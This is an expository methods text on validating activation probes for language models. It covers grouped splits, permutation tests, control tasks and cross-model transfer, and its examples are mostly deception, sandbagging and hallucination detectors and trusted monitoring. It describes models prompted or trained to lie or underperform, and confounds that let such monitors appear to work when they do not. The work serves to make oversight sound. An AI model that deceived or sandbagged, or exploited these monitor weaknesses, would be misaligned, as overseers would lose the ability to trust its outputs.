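Grouping by scenario tests the probe on new situations, grouping by template on new layouts, and grouping by topic on new subjects. Nyoma's split by subject, for example, left the role-play template in both the training and test sets. To test new scenarios and new templates together, the researcher has to discard examples that share only one of the two with the training data. With 20 scenarios in five templates each, there are 100 prompts. Training on 16 scenarios in four templates uses 64 of them,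 which leaves four that combine a new scenario with the new template and 32 to discard.

Cross-validation groups can also be too narrow. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, keep prompts that share a pair of names in the same fold, but a single name can still appear in different pairs in both the training and test data.

Matched pairs also need to stay together when the data is split, because separating them can make scores too low. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) probes for conflicts between a document and what the model remembers, using pairs that differ only in whether there is a conflict. With a random split, a test example often had its near-copy in the training set with the opposite label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, compared with 0.56 when both members of each pair stayed together. A researcher who used the random-split scores to choose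 a layer could have picked a poor one.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two errors in an earlier version of the same preprint, one that raised accuracy and one that lowered it. The probes predict which of two replies a person preferred. The first probe used the difference between the replies' activations, and the dataset contained each difference twice, once with its sign reversed. The probe had no constant term, so if it fitted one copy it automatically got the other right. Its accuracy was 84.5% when one copy was in the training set and the other in the test set. The second probe judged each reply separately. Its accuracy was 21.75%, below chance, because for 74% of test replies the other reply in the pair was in the training set with the opposite label.

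With whole pairs held out, the figures were 61.5% and 54.9%. Kirin also used many more pairs the second time and changed the method for cutting long conversations, so the split may not explain the whole difference. In the first version, Kirin treated the low score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. Kirin now recommends counting the pairs that cross the split and confirming that there are none.

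Some duplicates are hard to see in the text. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a control probe that should have had nothing to learn scored an AUROC near 1. The researchers compared the activations and found identical vectors in both the training and test data. They removed the leak by putting each cluster of duplicates in a single fold.

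### Shuffling the labels

A shuffled-label test estimates how well the probe would score if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. The researcher permutes the labels, trains and tests the probe again, and repeats this *B* times. If *c* of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (B + 1)

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the real labelling, which is as likely as any other if the labels are meaningless. With 20 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and a single shuffled run that matches or beats the real score raises the p-value to about 0.095. With 200 permutations, the minimum is 1/201, or about 0.005, which all five text representations reached in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025). Because the minimum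 depends only on the number of permutations, a researcher who reaches it should also report how far the real score lies above the shuffled ones.

The shuffle has to preserve the groups. The table shows the approximate score a probe would get on the 20-scenario dataset if it only recognised scenarios.

| Split | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Real | 1.0 |
| Random | Shuffled between prompts | 0.5 |
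| Random | Shuffled between whole scenarios | 1.0 |
| Grouped by scenario | Real | 0.5 |
| Grouped by scenario | Shuffled between whole scenarios | 0.5 |

Shuffling the labels prompt by prompt gives paraphrases of the same scenario different labels, so recognising the scenario no longer helps the detector. The shuffled score falls to 0.5, which makes the real score of 1.0 look convincing. If the labels are instead shuffled by scenario, all paraphrases of a scenario keep the same label, and the shuffled score stays high because the detector can still recognise the scenario.

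Even with a grouped split, a significance test is invalid if it treats prompts as independent, because 200 prompts from 20 scenarios provide only 20 independent labels. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated health data in which each of 20 to 80 people contributed 8 to 30 time windows and the labels were meaningless. With grouped splits throughout, tests that treated windows as independent gave a significant result at the 5% level in 68% to 80% of simulations, whereas a permutation test that moved each person's label as a unit did so in 2.5% to 10%.

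When each prompt produces both lies and honest answers, the researcher should instead shuffle labels within each prompt. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which probes for pockets in proteins, shuffles labels within each protein. Moving labels between proteins would also change the pocket sizes, which would lower the score needed for significance for reasons unrelated to the probe.

A permutation test cannot give a significant result when there are too few groups. For example, six scenarios with three in each class can be labelled in only 20 ways. Swapping the two classes gives a retrained probe the same AUROC, so at least two of the 20 labellings match the real score and the p-value cannot fall below 0.1.

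The test must also repeat every choice that used the labels, such as which layer to use. Suppose shuffled labels give an average AUROC of 0.5 at each of 32 layers, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the layers were independent, the best of the 32 scores would average about 0.60. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but the researcher can measure it by applying each shuffle to every layer and recording the best score.

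In another of Alve's simulations without any real effect, the analysis chose the best of eight classifiers. Shuffling the labels only for the chosen classifier gave false positives in 24% of runs, compared with 4% when the analysis chose the best classifier again after each shuffle. Each rate comes from only 25 to 30 runs. The choice should be repeated after each shuffle even with nested cross-validation, as in Di Cicco's study of code.

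The accuracy needed to beat chance can be high. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) reports the best accuracy from five depths in a small model. It also counts an accuracy of 0.2 as 0.8, because reversing the probe's predictions would give 0.8. With shuffled labels, the 95th percentile of scores calculated this way was 0.929.

Repeating the whole analysis for each permutation of the labels takes more computation, but least-squares probes, unlike logistic probes, do not need retraining each time. For fixed folds, their held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), a method for detecting whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, computes this matrix once per layer and reuses it for every permutation.

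### Random labels tied to words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how easily a probe can memorise. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept in every training and test sentence. For example, "run" might be tagged as a preposition throughout. A probe can predict such tags in new sentences only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

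They call the difference between accuracy on the real and random tags the probe's selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The real scores are almost identical, but the large network could have achieved most of its score by memorising words. Ordinary shuffling would not have revealed this, because it assigns different tags to different occurrences of the same word.

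The same method works for deception probes. The researcher gives each scenario a random label, trains the probe on some paraphrases of each scenario, and measures how well it predicts the labels of the other paraphrases. If it gets 95% right, then a score of 97% with the real labels on the same split is only weak evidence that the probe detects deception.

Critics have questioned what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them by returning the tag each word had in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so the result depends on the activations as well as the probe. These objections matter if selectivity is meant to measure the probe's complexity alone, but they matter less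 for a detector, where the concern is how easily this probe can recognise words or scenarios in these activations.

A low control score does not rule out reliance on word identity either. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) applied a control task to Llama-3-8B, using a sparse autoencoder to convert each activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Their probe got 88% of real part-of-speech tags right and 54% of random ones, and they conclude that word identity plays a minor role.

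However, a probe on the embedding layer, where each vector depends only on the token, also got 88% right. The word alone is therefore enough to reach that score, probably because most words are usually used as one part of speech and words used in similar ways have similar embeddings. The control shows that the probe did more than memorise arbitrary pairs of words and tags, but not that it used the context.

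### Random directions

One test compares the probe with random directions, which cannot memorise the examples because they are chosen without using the labels. If many random directions separate the classes as well as the probe does, the probe's score is not evidence that it learned anything specific to the behaviour. The deception probes of Asad and colleagues failed this test.

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the random directions should be drawn to match. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) draws them from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. In a test of whether a direction changes a model's output, it finds that directions fitted to shuffled labels are a stricter control than these random directions. Fitting can produce an effect even when the labels are meaningless, and a random direction does not account for this.

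*Learning to Read Out* replaces the activations themselves with random numbers, which serves the same purpose as the noise test for regression corrections.

### Limiting the probe

Limiting how freely a probe can fit its training data leaves less room for memorisation. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained probes to detect answers containing claims that the supplied documents do not support. They ran the documents, question and finished answer through a language model and gave the probe the model's average activation over the answer's tokens. They trained on 15,090 answers, tested on 2,700, and repeated the experiment with four models.

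When the probes used all the activation values and a default setting, training AUROC was as high as 0.9995, but test AUROC was 0.786 to 0.851. The gap between the two was 0.087 to 0.202. The smallest model had the best test score, probably because its activations have only 2,048 values, which gave the probe less freedom to memorise the training examples.

Rathmayr and colleagues then used principal component analysis to reduce each activation to the 512 directions in which the training activations varied most, which cut the probe from up to 5,121 parameters to 513. The gap shrank to between 0.009 and 0.013, and the test AUROC rose to between 0.879 and 0.894. They chose 512 using the test data, but the choice had little effect, since scores differed by at most 0.007 between 256 and 1,024 components.

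The researchers got a slightly higher test AUROC, 0.886 to 0.900, when they kept all the values and tuned the penalty on large weights, so reducing the number of dimensions was not essential. Either method controls memorisation of individual answers.

A detector can memorise groups of examples and still show only a small gap between training and test scores. If paraphrases of a scenario are in both the training and test sets, recognising the scenario raises both scores. Researchers often reduce the gap with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but Hewitt and Liang found that dropout did not reliably improve selectivity.

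### The language model's own memory

The language model can also memorise texts from its own training data. If it processes familiar text differently, a probe could detect this even in texts the probe has never seen. A grouped split therefore does not remove this confound.

Rupa and Andy tested for an internal sign that a model has memorised a text, using texts that models can reproduce, such as the opening of the MIT software licence. They paired each text with a paraphrase in the same style that the model had not memorised. A probe trained on a single pair could separate it perfectly just by recognising the words, so they trained on all the pairs but one, tested on the remaining pair, and repeated this for every pair. To vary the examples, they put 24 neutral openings in front of each text.

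With shuffled labels, the probe's accuracy was about 0.5. In a stricter comparison, the researchers trained the probe to separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. Accuracy in the middle layers still reached about 0.7 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 for Mistral-7B, so differences in wording carried over between texts. Probes for memorised text beat this baseline by an average of 0.347 for Pythia-70M, 0.191 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.297 for Mistral-7B.

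At most part of this margin reflects memory. In a similar comparison with seven texts, a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, which cannot have memorised any text, had an average margin of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model. More than half of the trained model's margin could therefore come from differences in wording that the paraphrase baseline missed. The margin peaked in the first layer of the random model but in the fourth layer of the trained one, which suggests that training added a different effect.

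A detector of honesty or correctness could be responding to familiarity if one class uses better-known facts. A model has probably seen "Paris is the capital of France" far more often than "Lyon is the capital of France", so a probe trained on such statements might learn familiarity instead of truth. The true version is usually more familiar even when both classes use the same facts, so the researcher also needs familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths.

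| | Familiar | Less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is the capital of France | Lutetium has atomic number 71 |
| False | Humans use only 10% of their brains | Lutetium has atomic number 68 |

A probe that detects truth should separate the rows, and one that detects familiarity would separate the columns. A direct measure of familiarity is how often a statement appears in the training data, but most developers do not release that data. A rough substitute is the average log probability that the model assigns to the statement's tokens, which the researcher can use as a nuisance feature.

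A model is likely to know more about subjects it has seen often, so familiarity may itself make correct answers more likely. A detector that relies on familiarity could therefore predict errors fairly well on average. It would be least useful for popular misconceptions, where the model may give a familiar but wrong answer.

### Confounds shared by training and test data

A probe can pass all these checks and still detect a confound that is present in both the training and test data, such as Nyoma's role-play template. Shuffling the labels would not reveal the confound, because the template would no longer predict them and the probe's score would fall to chance, as it would if the probe detected the behaviour. Limiting the probe's capacity would not help either, because one strong direction could be enough to detect the template.

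*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a probe on the activations of a model of brain recordings had an average AUROC of 0.793 with the true labels and 0.502 across 100 shuffles of the labels. The researchers conclude that the score depends on the labels, but rightly do not claim that it is free of other confounds.

Rathmayr and colleagues similarly caution that their probes may have learned peculiarities of the annotation rules, because the same rules determined the labels in both the training and test data. When they tested the probes on a different dataset without retraining, the AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for answers to questions but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. Summarisation was not a new task for the probes, since the original training data included summaries. The probes may therefore have learned to detect unsupported claims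 in summaries partly from features specific to that dataset.

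## Testing the detector on other models

A probe that has learned only the peculiarities of one language model should do badly on another, so success on a second model is evidence against this kind of memorisation. But researchers call three different tests "cross-model transfer", and success means something different in each.

| Test | What the researcher reuses | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|
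| Refitting the recipe | The prompts and training method, with a new probe for each model | The result was an accident of one model |
| Mapping the activations | The trained probe, unchanged | The probe's weights suit only one model |
| Reading another model's text | The whole detector, given text that a different model wrote | The signal exists only in the writer's internal state |

Length and format can still confound all three tests. A role-play instruction is long for every model that receives it, and Merzouk and colleagues found that all three models they tested encode how much of an answer remains. A detector that relies on such features may therefore transfer to other models just as well as one that detects lying.

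### Refitting the recipe

In the first test, the researcher runs the same prompts through a second model, labels its answers and trains a new probe on its activations. If this works in several models, the original result was not a fluke. But each new probe can learn the same confound. On Nyoma's data, for example, a probe on any model could probably classify every answer correctly from the role-play template alone.

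*Sandbagging is linearly separable in transformer activations*, a self-published post, reports probes that detected deliberate underperformance in Gemma and Qwen. The Qwen probe used layer 12 of 28, but the Gemma probe used layer 4 of 42. Layer 4 is so close to the input that the Gemma probe may have picked up something the prompt stated outright.

A detector's performance can depend more on how researchers elicit the lies than on which model they test. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 reasoning models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They found that detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt had elicited the lie, but every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training. The detectors may have relied on the prompt, although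 training a model to lie may also change how it represents a lie. Success on prompted lies, even in many models, is therefore weak evidence that a detector will recognise lies that no prompt requested.

### Reusing a probe through shared anchors

The second test keeps the probe's weights fixed. The researcher usually can't apply them directly to another model's activations, because each model has its own coordinates. A value that rises with lying in one model may track something unrelated in another, and the two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions.

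Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activation values, so a probe for one accepts the other's activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.480 for this direct transfer on trivia questions. Converting the activations to relative representations first raised the average to 0.940.

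A relative representation describes each example by its similarity to a fixed set of other examples, called anchors. The method has five steps.

1. Choose the anchors. Bakker and Louizos drew 300 at random from the training prompts for trivia and maths, and used all 600 training prompts for safety monitoring.
2. Run the anchors through each model. For each anchor, join the last prompt token's activations from all the layers into one long vector.
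3. Make the same kind of vector *u* for each example, and compute its angle to each anchor's vector *v*.
4. Train a probe on these angles in one model, then freeze it.
5. Compute the angles in the new model and apply the frozen probe. This requires no labels from the new model.

The angle in step 3 is

angle = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|))

With 300 anchors, every example becomes a list of 300 angles whatever the model's size, and the 17th is always the angle to the 17th anchor.

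Suppose one model represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new example as (1, 1.73). The example's angles to the anchors are 60° and 30°. A second model has the same arrangement rotated by a quarter turn and twice as large, so the anchors are (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and the example is (−3.46, 2). A raw probe that uses the example's first coordinate gets 1 in the first model and −3.46 in the second. The angles are still 60° and 30°, so a probe that uses the angles gives the same score in both. Real models differ by more than a rotation and a change of scale, so their angles match only approximately.

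If several source models are available, the researcher also has to choose which model's probe to reuse. Bakker and Louizos test each source model's probe on labelled data from the other source models and choose the one with the highest average AUROC. They call this calibration, although it does not adjust the probe. Choosing the probe this way raised the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.864 for detecting unsafe answers to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset.

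Across tasks, calibrated transfer kept 85% to 99% of the margin over chance that anchored probes had on their own model. It worked best for predicting which answer option the model would choose and worst for safety monitoring.

A frozen probe is not retrained on the new model, so its success there can't come from fitting that model's peculiarities. But it can still use what it memorised about the training prompts, because the anchors come from those prompts. If the probe has learned that examples close to the 17th anchor are deceptive, it will apply the same rule in the new model, so a grouped split is still necessary.

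Length can carry over in a similar way. If some anchors are long and others short, an example's angles to them may indicate its length in every model that encodes length. In safety monitoring, refusals are often short and use stock phrases, so a probe could transfer by detecting refusals.

Bakker and Louizos also shuffled the anchors' order in the new model, so that the probe applied its weights to the wrong angles. On BeaverTails, the AUROC fell from 0.812 to 0.524 as a result. On Toxic-chat, a set of real user conversations, it started at 0.816 and fell to 0.582. Most of the transfer therefore depends on particular anchors. The remainder on Toxic-chat must come from something that affects many of the angles in the same way, which could include length.

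### Changing the model and the prompts separately

If a detector's score falls when a researcher tests it on a new model with new prompts, the researcher can't tell which change was responsible. A two-by-two design tests the detector on both models with both sets of prompts. The "old" prompts are held-out examples of the same type as the training prompts. If the detector scores well on the old model with old prompts, the other three results have the following interpretations.

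| Old model, new prompts | New model, old prompts | New model, new prompts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The detector uses something common to both models and both prompt sets, either the behaviour or a shared confound |
| Low | High | Low | It depends on features of the old prompts, which the new model encodes too |
| High | Low | Low | It depends on the old model, or the mapping is poor |
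| High | High | Low | It can cope with either change but not with both |
| Low | Low | Low | It depends on both the old model and the old prompts |

Differences in difficulty can produce the same patterns, so the researcher should also train a probe on each new combination to see what score is possible.

Bakker and Louizos report two sets of safety results, each covering all four cells. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled each monitored model's answers. The table gives the AUROC of the anchored probes, with calibration where the model changed.

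| Training data | Same model, same dataset | Other model, same dataset | Same model, other dataset | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.702 | 0.651 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.796 |

The BeaverTails probe scored 0.702 on Toxic-chat, where a probe trained on Toxic-chat scored 0.875. Changing the dataset therefore lowered the score by 0.173, while changing the model lowered it by 0.085. For the Toxic-chat probe, the drops were 0.094 and 0.039 respectively. For both probes, changing the dataset lowered the score at least twice as much as changing the model, so a good result on a new model with familiar prompts is weak evidence of how the monitor will perform on unfamiliar ones.

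In another test, the researchers changed only the format of the trivia prompts. The standard prompt told the model to reply with just the letter of its choice, and the minimal prompt left out this instruction. The probes predicted the correct option, and the researchers did not retrain them for the minimal prompt. Averaged over six datasets, the AUROC of anchored probes on their own model fell by 8.1 points, from 0.937 to 0.856. Calibrated transfer started lower, at 0.896, but changed by only about 1.1 points, so under the minimal prompt a probe from another model did better than the model's own probe.

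Bakker and Louizos suggest that the best same-model probes use brittle features, which are predictive only for one model and one style of prompt. Transfer to a new model already removes their benefit, so changing the prompt has less effect. They call this explanation tentative because they tested only one family of prompt changes. The explanation also requires the brittle features to become misleading under the new prompt, because if they merely stopped helping, the same-model probe should have lost about 4.1 points, not 8.1.

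Calibration could also explain the difference. It selects probes that have already worked on several models, while the same-model average includes every model's own probe, good or bad. Testing uncalibrated transfer under the minimal prompt would help separate these explanations.

### One model reading another's text

In the third test, a second model reads the finished text, and the detector uses the second model's activations instead of those of the model that wrote the text.

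In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the answers using web searches, and its labels matched a human annotator's in 84% of 50 cases. The researchers trained a detector in each of five models on that model's own answers, then tested it on the other models' answers. The AUROC on the other models' answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the model's own. They conclude that the detectors mostly use signs of factual accuracy that do not depend on the model.

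Detectors built on larger models performed better, and answers from smaller models were easier to check. A larger model probably recognises more false details because it knows more. But the detectors also included adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. Obeso and colleagues point out that adapters are bigger in larger models, which may explain part of those models' advantage.

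In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found a similar effect of size. Their detector inserts a few trained vectors into the reader's input and applies a linear probe to one of the resulting activations. They trained detectors on three sizes of Qwen3 and on Gemma 3 12B, using trivia answers from each detector's own model. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but the best detector for a given writer was usually the one on the largest model, Qwen3-32B. The reader's size therefore seems to matter more than whether it wrote the answer. As in the study by Obeso and colleagues, detectors on larger models also had more trainable values.

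A detector's remaining advantage on its own model may come from having trained on that model's writing style rather than from access to the writer's knowledge. For one detector, based on Mistral-Small-24B, Obeso and colleagues found that training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers instead of Mistral's own changed the AUROC by no more than 0.02, so the source of the training text mattered little in that case.

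Here too, changing the dataset was a greater problem than changing the model that wrote the answers. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors for Gemma on two question sets and tested them on a third, still using Gemma's own answers, and the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.63.

Transfer between models is not in itself evidence of an internal signal, because a detector may not need internal activations to transfer. In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on one model and applied it unchanged to others. The detector used only the ten most probable tokens at each step, their probabilities, and the token the model wrote. In 17 of 18 comparisons, it did better than a transferred detector that used only the probabilities.

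If a second model finds the signal in the text, the signal need not be exclusive to the first model's internal state. But this doesn't show that the text contains everything the first model's activations do. Those activations depend on the first model's weights as well as the text, including the prompt. The second model can be given the same text, but it lacks those weights and the knowledge and abilities they encode.

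The reader's missing information matters more for some behaviours than for others. A well-informed reader can often detect a false date, because whether the date is false doesn't depend on who wrote it. A lie also requires that the writer knew the statement was false, so a reader may recognise a wrong answer without being able to tell whether the writer was lying or mistaken. A detector using the writer's own activations could have an advantage here. To measure that advantage, a researcher can train one detector on the writer's activations and another on the reader's, using the same labelled answers, and compare how well they distinguish lies from honest mistakes.

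In some tests of deception probes, one model already reads responses that another model wrote. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a self-published post, reuses responses that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, generated and graded with a 70-billion-parameter model. When another model reads such responses, the labels still describe what the 70B model did. A high score shows that the second model can recognise deception in text, but not that a probe would detect that model's own deception.

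### Model identity as a confound

Using several models creates a new confound if some supply most of the deceptive examples and others most of the honest ones. Suppose model A gives 80 deceptive and 20 honest answers, and model B gives 20 deceptive and 80 honest ones. A detector that only detects whether an answer came from model A has an AUROC of 0.80 on the combined data and 0.50 within each model.

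Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found an extreme case of this problem. They trained probes to detect sandbagging from the difference between deceptive and honest text. When the evaluation mixed text from different models, the probes caught 89% of the deceptive cases (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%). When deceptive and honest text came from the same model, the probes caught 2% (0% to 8%). The probes could also tell two models' honest answers apart with high accuracy, which shows that they had learned to recognise the models.

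These probes read text embeddings, not the suspect model's activations, so the result does not show that white-box detectors of sandbagging fail. But the same mistake is possible with activations. If a second model reads the text, its activations can encode the style of the model that wrote it, just as an embedding can. If the activations come from the models that wrote the text, differences between those models' weights also affect the activations directly.

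Even two versions of one model can cause this problem, as with Nyoma's knowing and naive liars. Researchers often train a copy of a model to deceive and use the original as the honest comparison, so a probe could learn to detect the extra training rather than the deception.

The remedy is to collect honest and deceptive answers from each model and calculate the score separately for each model. Lin and colleagues also recommend an honest-versus-honest baseline, which applies the same method to honest answers from two models. If the method separates the two models' honest answers nearly as well as it separates deceptive answers from honest ones, the original score is not evidence that it detects deception.

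They found a related problem in trusted monitoring, where a model that the developers trust reads another model's output and rates how suspicious it is. The ratings partly reflected whether the answer was wrong (r = −0.66). Sandbagging also produces wrong answers, so trusted monitoring needs the comparison with honest mistakes too.

An alternative called cross-context consistency did better, catching 67% of sandbagging at a false-alarm rate of 5%. *Same Question, Different Lies* describes this method, which compares the answers a model gives when asked the same question in several ways. Differences in style between models should therefore matter less.

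### When a probe fails to transfer

The Gemma and Qwen sandbagging probes each failed on the other model. The Gemma probe was 60% accurate on Qwen, and the Qwen probe was 50% accurate on Gemma, which is chance. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of −0.0016, so they were almost exactly at right angles. *Sandbagging is linearly separable in transformer activations* concludes that there is no universal sandbagging detector and that each model needs its own probe.

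The result does not support such a general conclusion. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always almost perpendicular, and without a mapping there is no reason for the coordinates of two models to correspond. Raw transfer between Llama and Mistral also failed in Bakker and Louizos's trivia tests, although anchors then revealed that the two models had a great deal in common. It is unknown whether the sandbagging probes would have transferred with a suitable mapping.

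A probe can fail to transfer because it memorised its training examples, because the two models encode the behaviour differently, because the mapping between them is poor, or because the new model has no readable sign of the behaviour. Three further tests help to distinguish these explanations: trying the probe on new scenarios in the old model, training a fresh probe on the new model, and using the same mapping to transfer a probe for something both models certainly encode, such as the topic of the prompt.

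| Explanation | Old probe, new scenarios | Fresh probe on new model | Transfer of a topic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised scenarios | Fails | May succeed | Succeeds |
| Model-specific code | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Poor mapping | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| No readable sign in new model | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

The fresh probe needs a grouped split, or it may succeed by memorising too. A mapping can preserve topics while losing subtler information, so success with a topic probe does not fully rule out a faulty mapping.

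Bakker and Louizos report a failure that some of these tests help to explain. Their probes predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether a model would solve a maths problem. A probe transferred to GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of only 0.524, but one trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so the model's internal state contained a usable signal. Trivia probes transferred to the same model scored 0.944 or more, which makes a general failure of anchoring unlikely. However, the trivia probes used different anchors, and the maths anchors may have been a poor match for this model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that GPT-OSS's routing of each token through only some parts of its network, called experts, might also contribute.

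Their most informative failure was on Llama-3.2-3B with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Probes trained on other models to identify the correct option averaged an AUROC of 0.464 on this model, although its own probe did well. The model chose the correct option only 55.8% of the time, the lowest accuracy of the six models. Across all six models and datasets, probes transferred better to more accurate models (rank correlation 0.976).

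This pattern could arise if the transferred probes detect which option a model chooses. An accurate model usually chooses the correct option, so such a probe seems to detect the truth, but it would identify the correct option less often in a model that is often wrong. Transferred probes can detect a model's choice, since probes trained to predict it transferred almost perfectly. Scoring the probes separately on questions that the model got wrong would test this explanation, because a probe that detects the model's choice should tend to pick the wrong option on those questions.
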